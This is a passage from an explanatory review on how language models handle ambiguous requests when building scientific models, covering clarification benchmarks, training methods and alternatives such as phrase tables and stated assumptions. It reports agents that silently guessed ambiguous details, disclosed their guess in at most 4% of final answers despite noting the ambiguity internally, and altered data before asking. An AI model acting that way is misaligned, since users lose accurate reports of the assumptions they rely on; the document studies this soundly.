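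Without any instruction about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer at once. GPT-5.4 made between 0.8 and 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, depending on the kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.6 did about the same. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 other instructions. These are its results on the factual questions:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Irrelevant questions per conversation (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
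|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Simply instructing GPT-5.4 to ask removed most of the wrong assumptions, but the model then often asked about something the user had already explained. Conversations became more than twice as long, and final accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The instruction worked better for charts, where the share of conversations without any of these faults rose from 19.9% to 29.6%.

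Dutta and colleagues had a coding assistant write the optimised prompt by reviewing 600 conversations and drafting instructions against recurring mistakes. The prompt gave the highest share of faultless conversations on all three kinds of task, but the 600 conversations came from the same three benchmarks, which may have improved its results. A question counted as "irrelevant" if it was not about anything on the user's list, so a sensible question about a detail that this user happened not to care about would count against the language model.

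Newer models do not always ask for clarification more often than older ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a partner tells the language model which piece to place. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%, and the older GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. How often a language model asks seems to depend on how its developer trained it as well as on its ability.

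Language models ask more often when a wrong guess would change data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models as agents that can alter data through software tools. In 495 runs with ambiguous tasks, the agents asked before changing any data in 56.8% and changed data before asking in 38.8%. On clear tasks, the rate of unnecessary questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also completed the fewest clear tasks.

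### Agents that build predictive models

Of these tasks, the one most like the ecologist's comes from data science. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a table and an instruction to build a model that predicts one of its columns. In the clear version of one task, the agent had to predict the number of bicycles rented, in a column named "count". In the ambiguous version, the agent was told to predict "value", and the table had two equally plausible columns, "val_1" and "val_2".

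GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong column in 63% of 51 such tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. Nothing in the materials identified the right column, so a guess should be wrong about half the time. The agents' real fault was rarely telling the user that they had guessed. At most 4% of the final answers disclosed the guess clearly enough for the user to change it, even where the agent had recorded the ambiguity in its working notes. The resulting predictive models ran normally, as a reaction network built on the wrong reading of "eat" would.

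The agents could not ask questions in those runs. When Stoisser and colleagues allowed one question of fewer than 50 words, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 predicted the right column rose from 27% to 71%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 55% to 96%.

Whether an agent asked depended on the prompt and on what information was missing. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the ambiguous columns and none of the clear ones. In a second set of tasks, the column was clear but the instructions omitted how the predictions would be scored. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked in these tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of them. With a more permissive prompt, agents asked more often in both sets, but they also asked about clear tasks. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions about columns, 88% were about style.

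Anyone who opens the table can see the two similar columns, but nothing in the files shows that a scoring rule is missing. The case of wolf births is more like the missing scoring rule, because a language model can fill in the missing information without detecting that it is missing.

### Agents that are told they may ask

Agents have become much better at asking during 2026, at least when someone invites them to. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". The agents can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a missing detail. Agents can notice many of the gaps only after they start work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents solved at most 5% of the time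 without asking, so agents rarely succeed by guessing.

In the spring, GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks when it had all the details, but 17% when it had to ask for them. It asked about only 23% of the missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% and solved 39% of the tasks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

On the early December 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, GPT-6 Astra 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-5.4 just under 10%. The scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. An agent can hardly reach 77% without asking most of the right questions. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because Scale Labs give two results for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% in the text and 38% in the table, so the procedure may have changed.

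*SWE-Clar* also instructs agents to ask questions, in this case before they write any code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based its 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, and another language model played the client. Afterwards, the agents answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. Even the weakest of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 71.8%. Talking to the client raised the share of Luna's programs that passed every test from 6% to 49%.

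An agent can misunderstand the answer it gets. Li and colleagues found that agents later misstated 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. An ecologist who explains what happens to the wolves should still check the resulting reaction.

### Ambiguous sentences about business processes

In the test closest to scientific modelling, language models had to turn sentences into formal rules about a business process. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) used records of loan applications, farm subsidies and insurance claims, each listing activities in the order they happened. The formal language has eight templates for rules about these activities. For instance, Response(a, b) means that if a occurs, b must occur later, and Precedence(a, b) means that b may occur only after a.

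Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 12 sentences that a language model should not translate without further information. They gave a reason for each one, and the reasons fall into five types:

| Problem | Number of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The language has no suitable template | 1 | An application is validated "at most two times", but the template for upper limits only allows a limit of one |
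| The activity is not in the record | 2 | A rule about "abort editing", where the record only has "abort payment" |
| The sentence does not name the activities | 2 | A claim should not undergo "two conflicting actions" |
| Several activities fit the wording | 3 | "Calculations must occur after editing", where the record has both "begin editing" and "finish editing" |
| The wording is too tentative for a strict rule | 4 | Making and revoking a decision "can sometimes coexist" |

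Only some of these are strictly ambiguous. The sentence about validation is clear, but the formal language can't express it, much as the Rostock language can't express a predator that gets full. "Sometimes" is vague. The sentences that fit several activities are the most like "eat" and "produces", because an ordinary word leaves open a distinction that the formal language requires. One of them says that "receiving an objection" can happen only once, but the record has two kinds of objection, so the limit could apply to each kind separately, to one of them, or to both together.

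The instructions told the models explicitly to ask whenever a sentence was ambiguous or incomplete. Norouzifar and colleagues marked each response with one of four colours:

- **Green:** a relevant question about the actual problem.
- **Yellow:** a question about something else.
- **Grey:** no rules and no question.
- **Red:** rules without any question.

o3 did best. In nearly all cases it asked a relevant question or held back from writing rules, and its one clear failure was a sentence about an offer that the bank sends "via mail only", a category missing from the record. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro came next but asked suitable questions only occasionally. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner did worse than the Gemini models. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 Nano came last and consistently wrote rules without asking, despite the instruction.

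How well a model translated did not predict how well it asked questions. In a separate test with clear sentences and a few worked examples, DeepSeek Chat found 92% of the correct rules and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 95%. A team that chose a model by its accuracy on clear descriptions could easily choose one that never asks.

The test used twelve sentences, which is too few for precise comparisons. All twelve needed a question or a refusal, so a language model that questioned every sentence would have looked excellent. The language models tested were from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

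### One expert and six questions

Norouzifar and colleagues also tried o3 with a real user, an expert at the Dutch employee insurance agency UWV. The expert described how the agency handles claims, and o3 replied with six questions before writing any rules. In the first, o3 pointed out that an activity in the description, "Unblock Claim 2", was not in the record. The expert confirmed that the activity didn't exist and withdrew it.

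o3 also asked about a domain term. The expert had used "an objection" in two places, and o3 asked which of the two kinds of objection in the record each one meant. The expert said that one kind applied to rejected claims and the other to claims already paid. o3 then asked whether a blocked claim must always be unblocked in the end. The expert said no, so a rule requiring it would have been wrong.

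The six questions did not cover every assumption. According to the description, the second blocking mechanism leads to rejection. o3's final rules include this, but they also state that a claim can be rejected only after that kind of block. The expert had not said so, and none of the questions covered it.

The rules had little effect on the process model that the software built from them and the records. Most of the rules covered things the software could find without help or could not enforce. The process model improved more when the expert reviewed it and described what was wrong.

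### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

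The rule is not strict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as a guideline to state assumptions and ask when appropriate. OpenAI explains in its own summary of the Model Spec that developers and users can override most of the guidelines. A company that builds a modelling tool could therefore instruct the language model to ask about every missing detail, or never to ask.

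Stating assumptions is the more useful half of the guideline for the ecologist. A language model that writes "I assumed that each sheep eaten leads to one new wolf" has followed the guideline without asking anything. Almost none of the agents in the data-science tasks stated their assumptions, though they could have.

The wording does not settle whether a model should ask in less obvious cases. Most people would agree that it should ask before deleting files, because deletion is drastic. But a coefficient of 2 in a reaction has no visible consequences until someone relies on the simulation, so a language model could reasonably treat it as a detail not worth asking about.

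### Why training may favour guessing

Developers train language models partly by having human raters compare replies to the same prompt, then making the preferred kind of reply more likely. Su and Cardie argue that this rewards whatever raters find helpful, and that a model will not express uncertainty if doing so earns a lower score. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also describes current language models as trained to answer quickly, and cites earlier work in which they asked less often than people did.

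Raters who judge a single reply may have to choose between a complete reaction network and a reply that only asks a question about wolf births. A rater who had the same reading in mind as the language model will prefer the network. A rater with no particular reading in mind may also prefer it because it looks finished. The benefit of the question appears only in the reply after the user's answer, and the raters never see that reply.

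This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Testing it would require training two copies of one language model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations, and comparing how often each asks. Benchmarks could also contribute, because many contain only fully specified tasks, and a developer who uses them to guide training has no reason to reward asking.

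### Training with simulated turns

If scoring single replies is the problem, one can score the conversation after more turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed a method that scores a clarifying question by simulating later turns. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) describes this method as training for success in future turns, which encourages a question if it makes the request answerable under several interpretations.

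In the pasture example, suppose that 70% of users who write "wolves eat sheep" mean reading B (the sheep becomes a second wolf) and 30% mean reading A (the number of wolves stays the same). Suppose also that a correct network scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Writing B immediately would score 0.7 on average. Asking first and then writing the correct network would score 0.9 after a deduction of, say, 0.1 for the user's trouble, so the training would favour asking. If 95% of users meant B, writing it immediately would score 0.95, and the training would favour that instead. The same procedure can therefore teach a language model when not to ask, if the simulated users resemble the real ones.

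*Learning to Clarify* (2024), by Maximillian Chen, Ruoxi Sun and colleagues, introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which trains a language model to choose between asking and answering in conversations of several turns. It starts from conversations labeled at each point with whether the system should ask or answer. The model writes its own reply at one of these points, and if it answers when it should ask, or the reverse, the reply becomes a negative example. If it chooses the right action, a program continues the conversation with a simulated user and treats the result as a positive example only if the conversation ends with the right answer. The training then makes the positive examples more likely relative to the negative ones. An appropriate, well-timed question therefore still counts as a failure if the model can't use the answer, as happened to several participants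 in the Rostock interviews.

Trinh and colleagues rewarded the quality of the questions more directly. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a missing detail, with recall, the share of the missing details that it asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five missing details has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. After training with a reward based on this measure, a language model with 32 billion weights asked better questions and solved a larger share of tasks. Training on programming tasks also improved performance on database tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical missing details.

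*When to Ask, When to Answer* trains a small additional program to decide whether to ask, and leaves the language model unchanged. The program is meant to ask only when the answer would change the result. The study reports that the program came closer to the right number of questions than two standard training methods did.

### CLAIM

The methods above need labelled conversations, simulated users or known gaps. Yang and colleagues generate their training data from disagreement between language models, without human labels:

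1. Five different language models answer the same request, for example "Recommend some coffee shops". A program groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy. If it is at least 0.45, the request counts as unclear.
2. Another language model judges whether the request itself lacks essential information. If the two verdicts differ, a further language model decides.
3. For an unclear request, a language model writes three questions about different missing details, such as location or price, and simulates a user's answer to each.
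4. The five language models answer the original request again with the new information. The program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most.
5. A language model with 8 billion weights learns from about 10,000 such examples, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

The threshold in the first step is very low. If four of the five answers agree and one differs, the entropy with natural logarithms is

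−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

One differing answer is therefore enough to mark a request as unclear, and the second step has to filter out the requests that were wrongly marked.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each request, and a fixed formula scores them by how well they match the example. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. This step improved the model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask or answer, from 79.6% to 81.9% on one benchmark.

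| Language model | ClariLM test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 55.7% | 82.9% | 53.1% |
| ClariLM, an earlier method | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| CLAIM | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

The figures are the shares of requests for which the language model correctly decided whether to ask. CLAIM does about as well as ClariLM, which was trained on about 120,000 examples. On CLAMBER, the broadest of the three benchmarks, CLAIM makes the wrong decision about a third of the time. When it does ask, its questions address the right missing detail in only 57 to 64% of cases, depending on the benchmark, according to an automatic judge.

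CLAIM's result on IN3 hides how often it asks unnecessarily. The published percentages imply that 95 of the 108 requests needed a question, so a program that always asked would be right 88% of the time, slightly more often than CLAIM. CLAIM's accuracy and F1 imply that it asked about 87 of the 95 unclear requests and about 6 of the 13 clear ones.

The method can also miss an ambiguity that all five language models miss. If all five translated "wolves eat sheep" with reading B, only the separate judgement in the second step could mark the sentence as unclear. If that judgement did not mark it either, the sentence would enter the training data as an example of when not to ask.

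## Ways to settle a meaning without asking

If a system does not ask whether "wolves eat sheep" means that the wolves also multiply, its designers can fix the reading in advance, or let the system choose one and make the choice easy to see.

### A table of phrases

The simplest way to settle what phrases mean is to put a table of their meanings in the prompt. *Automatic Generation of SBML Kinetic Models from Natural Language Texts Using GPT* (Maeda and Kurata, 2023) does this in KinModGPT, a system that turns descriptions of biochemical reactions into kinetic models. GPT-4 and two older language models could not write a valid file in SBML, the standard format for kinetic models, even for one decaying protein. In KinModGPT, the language model instead uses a table of which reaction each phrase stands for to translate the description into a simpler notation, and ordinary software converts the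 result to SBML. With GPT-4, this produced valid models that matched the descriptions in all four test problems, the largest of which had 50 reactions.

Kreikemeyer and colleagues adapted the table to their own notation:

| Phrase | Reaction |
|---|---|
| E catalyzes the conversion of X to Y | X + E → Y + E |
| X is converted into Y | X → Y |
| X and Y bind to form Z | X + Y → Z |
| X dissociates into Y and Z | X → Y + Z |
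| X is produced (or transcribed) | → X |
| X degrades (or decays) | X → nothing |

GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the biochemical test items when its prompt included this table and two worked examples. The reference answers follow the same conventions as the table, so the score is little evidence of how well the prompt would work for users with different conventions.

Suppose such a user writes "A produces B" and means that A turns into B. The table has no row for a sentence that names the producer, and the nearest row gives → B, which ignores A. GPT-4o might instead write A → A + B from its general knowledge. Both reactions are wrong for this user, and neither would cause an error message.

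The gap is hard to close because the language model decides which row a phrase belongs to. Maeda and Kurata consider it a strength that descriptions need not match the table exactly. The Rostock group's two worked examples include "emerges" and "vanishes", which are not in the table. The table therefore fixes the reaction only after the model has picked a row, and different wording could still lead it to pick another.

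Users can edit the table. Maeda and Kurata keep theirs in a plain text file, so a modeller can, for example, replace an irreversible enzyme equation with a reversible one. An ecologist could add a row that turns "X eats Y" into X + Y → 2 X, which is reading B (the sheep becomes a second wolf). This row would suit the pasture, but it would also make P5's wumpus multiply. The determinism that the Rostock participants asked for has the same drawback. The ecologist could attach conditions to the row, but the language model would then have to judge whether they hold.

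### Controlled vocabularies

A controlled vocabulary replaces everyday words with terms that have agreed definitions. Biologists maintain large ones, called ontologies. OBO Foundry's *Relation Ontology* is a collection of relations such as "part of" and "develops from", meant mainly to standardize them across other ontologies.

The ontology does not specify how "eats" affects a population. OBO Foundry's file for the ontology lists "eats" without a definition in words. LinkML's *BioticInteractionType*, a draft list that refers to the ontology, defines "eats" as consuming a material entity through a mouth or other oral opening. This definition applies to both wolves and tourists eating sheep, and it does not cover deaths or births.

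The ontology's "preys on" is more specific, because the predator has to kill its target to eat it or feed it to its group. That rules out reading C, in which the sheep survives, but fits both reading A, in which the number of wolves stays the same, and reading B.

"Produces" has a loose definition, under which A produces B if some process that occurs in A has B as an output. The copy on AgroPortal includes a comment that this does not quite distinguish production (A → A + B) from transformation (A → B). TDWG's *Biorelations*, a vocabulary for biodiversity data, has a similar definition and allows the term to cover both in doubtful cases. The definition on Encyclopedia of Life, an online reference work about species, includes substances that an organism produces "either during its life or after death".

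The looseness makes sense in a database, because a record that a fungus produces a toxin is useful whether or not the fungus survives. A reaction network needs that detail, though, and a language model would not find it by looking up the official definition.

The relations in VERA, a tool for teaching ecology, come closer because each one leads to simulation code. An, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Assistance for Inquiry-Based Modeling*, describe how students draw species and connect them with one of five relations, after which software turns the drawing into a simulation of individual animals:

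| Relation | What happens in the simulation |
|---|---|
| X destroys Y | Y loses some or all of an individual, and X gains no carbon |
| X consumes Y | Y loses some or all of an individual, and X gains carbon from it |
| X produces Y | X creates Y while the simulation runs |
| X becomes Y on death | Y appears when X dies |
| X affects Y | Y grows faster or more slowly |

Vera's "consumes" matches neither reading A nor reading B. In *Learning Ecology with Vera using Conceptual Models and Simulations* (Rugaber, Bunin and colleagues, 2025), a consumption rate of 0.2 means that the sheep take 20% of the grass's available carbon. Sheep without grass starve, but births have their own settings. In the standard example, a wolf can have five cubs every 12 months from the age of 30 months. Vera has no relation for an ecologist who wants each eaten sheep to become a wolf.

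VERA also separates "produces" from "becomes on death", so a user can specify whether the producer survives. It is unclear from the published description whether a production rate of 1 for sheep means one unit per time step from each sheep or one from the whole flock. With the 1,200 sheep in the standard example, the two readings differ by a factor of 1,200. A user could find out which one the code implements by running it.

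A vocabulary like VERA's is useful because it makes a choice of meaning precise, but someone or something still has to make that choice. A language model that translated plain English into VERA's terms would have to choose between "consumes" and "destroys".

### Blanks and policies

INDRA postpones the choice by leaving blank whatever the text doesn't specify, a rule Gyori and colleagues call "don't know, don't write". Its record of "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2" has slots for the enzyme, the target and details such as the phosphorylation site, which this sentence doesn't give. The record can also hold the original sentence. When INDRA assembles a runnable model, it fills in the missing mechanism using a policy the user selects.

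The one-step policy gives a single reaction with one constant:

MEK1 + ERK2 → MEK1 + phosphorylated ERK2

The two-step policy has the proteins bind first:

MEK1 + ERK2 ⇌ MEK1·ERK2

MEK1·ERK2 → MEK1 + phosphorylated ERK2

This takes three constants: one for binding, one for separating again and one for completing the reaction. INDRA's default values are 10⁶ per molar per second, 0.1 per second and 100 per second. If there is much more ERK2 than MEK1, each MEK1 molecule then phosphorylates ERK2 at a rate of roughly

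100 · S ÷ (S + 100) per second

where S is the concentration of free ERK2 in micromolar. This is the same levelling-off as in Holling's formula for predators. At a concentration of 1, each MEK1 molecule phosphorylates about one ERK2 molecule per second, and a one-step reaction with a constant of 10⁶ gives practically the same result. At 1,000 the two-step policy gives about 91 per second and the one-step policy 1,000. A modeller who expects low concentrations can use the simpler policy at little cost.

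For the pasture, a similar system would store "wolves eat sheep" with births left blank, and a policy would fill them in. The ecologist could then switch the whole model from reading A to reading B with one setting, without editing the description. But INDRA's policies apply to the entire model or to one type of statement, so a policy that adds births to eating would apply to tourists as well as wolves. Gyori and colleagues consider policies for individual statements feasible, but the user would then have to keep statements about the same molecules consistent.

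A wrong policy for "eat" would also do more damage than a wrong policy for "phosphorylates". Readings A and B of "eat" differ in whether a wolf is born, while the two schemes above differ in how fast ERK2 gains a phosphate group, and MEK1 survives in both.

INDRA handles rewording fairly well within a narrow range. Of eleven variants of "Wip1 inactivates ATM", eight produced the intended record. Of the three that failed, one had a spelling error and another had a grammatical error.

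INDRA did badly outside that range. When Kreikemeyer and colleagues ran it on their 62 biochemical items, it returned a non-empty model for only about 42%, and none was completely right. It usually found only a small part of the reactions, often with a wrong rate constant. The group attributes this mainly to INDRA's different purpose, since it needs descriptions with specific patterns and phrasing. INDRA also seemed to return a model only when it found the molecules in one of its databases, and it missed many even though their names came from a standard protein database.

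The result is stronger evidence against INDRA's older language software than against the use of blanks and policies. A current language model could fill in the same kind of record, but it would be hard to get it to leave a slot blank when it has a plausible guess, given how readily Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired altered proofs it should have copied.

### Stating the assumption

The Rostock participants saw their reactions without commentary because Kreikemeyer and colleagues had put "Do not provide any explanation" into the language model's instructions. In early trials, the model had often added elaborate explanations of what it generated.

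A brief explanation could have helped. For reading B, it might be "each time a wolf eats a sheep, there is one fewer sheep and one more wolf". Software can derive this explanation by subtracting the numbers on the left of the reaction from those on the right, so it always matches the model that will run. If a language model writes the explanation separately, it may not match the reaction. For A → A + B, the explanation would be "A stays the same and there is one more B", which a biochemist can check without knowing the notation.

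Some systems write down their assumptions before they build anything. In *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts*, Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig (2026) use a language model to generate formal models of machines and queues that change state when an event occurs. The language model first writes "plausible facts" in plain English, for example that a busy processor with an empty queue must become idle. It then generates the formal model from these facts, and the modeller can regenerate both.

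The system also checks the facts. The language model extracts conditions from the original description, for example, that an idle processor becomes busy when a job arrives. The system then translates the facts and conditions into logic and tests whether the conditions follow from the facts. If they do not, it has the facts revised. Vasa and colleagues report a substantial improvement in logical consistency.

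This would catch a language model that overlooked a sentence about wolf births. It would probably not catch a wrong guess about a missing detail, because a language model writes both the facts and the conditions, and if it assumed reading A in both, they would agree. The logic also has only true and false values, so it could express that eating adds a wolf but not easily how many sheep that takes.

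A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it. In a model with 50 reactions, 50 lines of explanation would make the two or three that matter hard to find. The system could show only the lines for details missing from the description, but it would then have to detect those details, and it would miss some and flag others wrongly. The user must also know enough to object. In the Rostock interviews, P4 thought that being able to check whether the output makes sense was the most important part of working with the assistant, and that the assistant was best suited to people who already knew the formal language. Explanations in plain English remove the need to know the notation, but the user still needs to know about the subject being modelled, such as wolves.

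### Several models at once

A system can also return readings A and B together, which sometimes shows that the choice between them doesn't matter. In the first unit of time, the flock falls from 5 sheep to about 2.8 under A and about 2.1 under B, so a farmer who wants to know whether 20 wolves will shrink the flock gets the same answer from both. But a farmer considering better grass gets opposite advice and still has to decide which reading is right.

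Scientists who are unsure of the mechanism may want several models anyway. Researchers had proposed several explanations for how melanoma cells adapt to the drug vemurafenib, and Gyori and colleagues used INDRA to build alternative models of the process. But an ecologist who knows that wolves breed doesn't need the second model and has to delete it.

The number of models also grows quickly. A description containing three "eat" sentences with two readings each and two "produces" sentences with three each allows 2³ · 3² = 72 models. The system could start from its best guess and change one sentence at a time, which requires only eight models, including the original, but it would miss cases where two changes matter only in combination.

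A set of models can also mislead if it omits the right one. An ecologist who needs a model with ten sheep per new wolf, but receives only A and B, may wrongly assume that the right model is somewhere between them.

### Trial runs

Running a model can expose a misreading, as in Gyori and colleagues' work on p53. They knew from earlier research that the protein's activity should stay raised after damage to one strand of DNA and rise and fall in waves after damage to both. Their first description produced neither pattern. The published diagram they had worked from left out the processes that inactivate two of the proteins, and adding these corrected the response to single-strand damage. The waves were still missing because nothing in the model caused a delay. They introduced one by adding a sentence saying that ATM activates itself.

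The problem with "ATM phosphorylates itself" came to light in the same way in a more detailed version. So the runs revealed both missing facts and an unsuitable reading, even in a model of only about ten sentences.

All of this depended on knowing the right curves beforehand, but many people build a model because they don't know what will happen. A user might also keep adding sentences until the curve looks right, which could produce the right curve for the wrong reason. Gyori and colleagues could support their additions from the literature, but a less careful user might not check it.

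Users can also find explanations for almost any simulated curve. An and colleagues had biology students build a pasture in VERA step by step. The students saw the sheep starve without grass and multiply without limit when the grass never ran out, and explained both sensibly. After adding wolves, one student reported a stable flock and a large wolf population, and another a flock that shrank to a very low level. An and colleagues do not mention either student doubting the model.

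The 52 students who took tests before and after improved significantly on questions about biology but not on questions about modelling. This result is only weak evidence about catching misreadings, because the modelling questions were mostly about what models are for.

A better trial run for this purpose would isolate the doubtful sentence. Suppose the system starts with one wolf and ten sheep, switches off everything except eating, and runs the model until nothing more happens:

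| Reading | Sheep at the end | Wolves at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A: the number of wolves stays the same | 0 | 1 |
| B: each sheep becomes a wolf | 0 | 11 |
| C: the sheep survives | 10 | no end, the wolves keep increasing |
| Ten sheep per new wolf | 0 | 2 on average |

The ecologist doesn't need to know what the full model should do, only whether one wolf and ten sheep can make eleven wolves. For "A produces B", two such runs are enough. Starting with 100 units of A, the reaction A → B stops at 100 units of B, while the other two never stop. Starting without any A, only → B forms B. The comparison also works before the user has supplied any rates, because for these readings any positive constant leads to the same end state. (The mixture with ten sheep per wolf needs the ratio of its two constants.)

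### Remembered choices

After one participant's Lotka-Volterra description clashed with the reading the language model had learned, Kreikemeyer and colleagues concluded that future systems should let users specify preferences or should learn from past interactions. An ecologist would then correct the system's reading of "eat" once, and the system would apply the corrected reading to later descriptions.

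The correction must not be applied too broadly. If the system stores "eating adds an eater", the tourists multiply again. It is safer to store the fact about the animals, that "when wolves eat sheep, each sheep becomes a wolf". Even this could later be wrong for the same species and verb, because the ecologist's next study might model how many sheep a pack kills in one winter, when no cubs are born.

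P3's stray rate of 5.2 shows how old information can enter a new model without warning. A purpose-built memory could reduce this risk by linking each choice to a project and showing that choice whenever it affects a reaction.

Learning a user's preferred meaning from past behaviour is riskier than using an explicit setting, because the user may have accepted reading A without noticing it. If the system counts every uncorrected output as a preference, it will repeat the mistake more reliably in the next model.

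### Comparing the methods

No one seems to have compared these methods on the same descriptions, so the ratings here are judgements from how each one works.

| Method | Effort for the user | Consistency between descriptions | Chance that a wrong reading passes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of phrases | None, unless the user edits it | High for listed phrases | High for users with another convention |
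| Vocabulary tied to a simulator | Learning the terms | High once the term is right | Moderate |
| Blanks and policies | One setting per model | High, even where wolves and tourists should differ | Moderate |
| Stated assumption | Reading a line per gap | Unchanged | Low if the user reads it |
| Several models | Comparing them | Unchanged | Low if the right one is included |
| Trial run of the whole model | Judging curves | Unchanged | High for believable curves |
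| Trial run of one sentence | Checking a few numbers | Unchanged | Low if the user looks |
| Remembered choice | One correction | High within a project | High when the subject changes |

The methods that make readings more consistent do little to expose a wrong one. Showing the assumption or its effects exposes a wrong reading, but the next description may still be read differently, so it makes sense to combine the two approaches. For the pasture, a policy could supply reading B as the default, software could print "one sheep fewer, one wolf more" beside the reaction, and the system could save the ecologist's correction for the rest of the project. The ecologist would have to read one line for each doubtful sentence, which is probably less trouble than answering a question. However, the simulation runs even if the ecologist doesn't read the line.

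## The argument for asking the user

Unlike a printed assumption, a question makes the system wait for the user before it builds the model. The case for asking has six premises:

1. The possible readings of a term lead to different results.
2. The description often doesn't determine which reading the user wants.
3. The user may not notice that the system chose the wrong reading.
4. The system can detect such cases.
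5. The user can answer the question, and the system can use the answer.
6. The question costs less than the error it prevents.

The first premise holds for "eat", since reading A (the number of wolves stays the same) and reading B (the sheep becomes a second wolf) lead to opposite advice for a farmer about better grass. The second holds for "A produces B" whenever the rest of the description doesn't mention what happens to A. The fourth holds in part, because a list of typical gaps would catch the common ones, but detectors miss cases and raise false alarms. The other three depend on how people behave, and most evidence on that comes from outside scientific modelling.

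### Errors that users overlook

The system can't guess and rely on users to correct it, because they won't catch every wrong reading. An ecologist who sees sheep + wolf → wolf, knows the notation and happens to think about wolf births will object at once, but many users won't meet all of these conditions.

*Learning Programming of Agent-based Modeling with LLM Companions* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 people as they built simulations in NetLogo, a programming language for models made of individual agents such as animals or voters. The researchers classed 17 participants as experts, in NetLogo or in programming generally, and 13 as novices. Participants chose their own tasks, such as modeling how honeybees regulate the temperature of a hive, and worked first with ChatGPT and then with NetLogo Chat, the researchers' own assistant.

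Almost all the novices pasted the generated code into NetLogo without reading much of it. The experts concentrated on the code, often skipped the explanations and tended to copy only parts. One expert realised that the generated code would override his own ideas and edited it by hand. One novice said she understood only 20% of what she was reading and so couldn't check it.

Many of the faults in these sessions were syntax errors, which NetLogo reports. NetLogo gives no error message when a language model misreads "eat", so not reading the code would be riskier in that case. Most participants used GPT-3.5. Current language models make far fewer syntax errors, but people may have even less reason to read code that runs the first time.

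Careful reading may not be enough either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people formal rules for a team playing capture the flag and asked whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to satisfy. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They tended to approve the rules, and were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference.

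Those rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, so an ecologist would probably do better with a reaction that has three names and an arrow. The tendency to approve is still a concern for any system that shows a finished model and waits for objections.

People also miss errors that take no technical knowledge to spot. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the assistant's answer. Two of the three answers each participant saw broke a requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week. When the assistant asked no questions, participants accepted 39% of the flawed answers unchanged and named the error in only 38%.

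Specialists overlook gaps too. *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting* describes telephone software whose specification didn't give a minimum or maximum length for passwords. Engineers at Nortel had inspected the specification repeatedly without noticing. The gap led to an error in the program, which their testing also missed. Researchers found the problem when they built a formal model.

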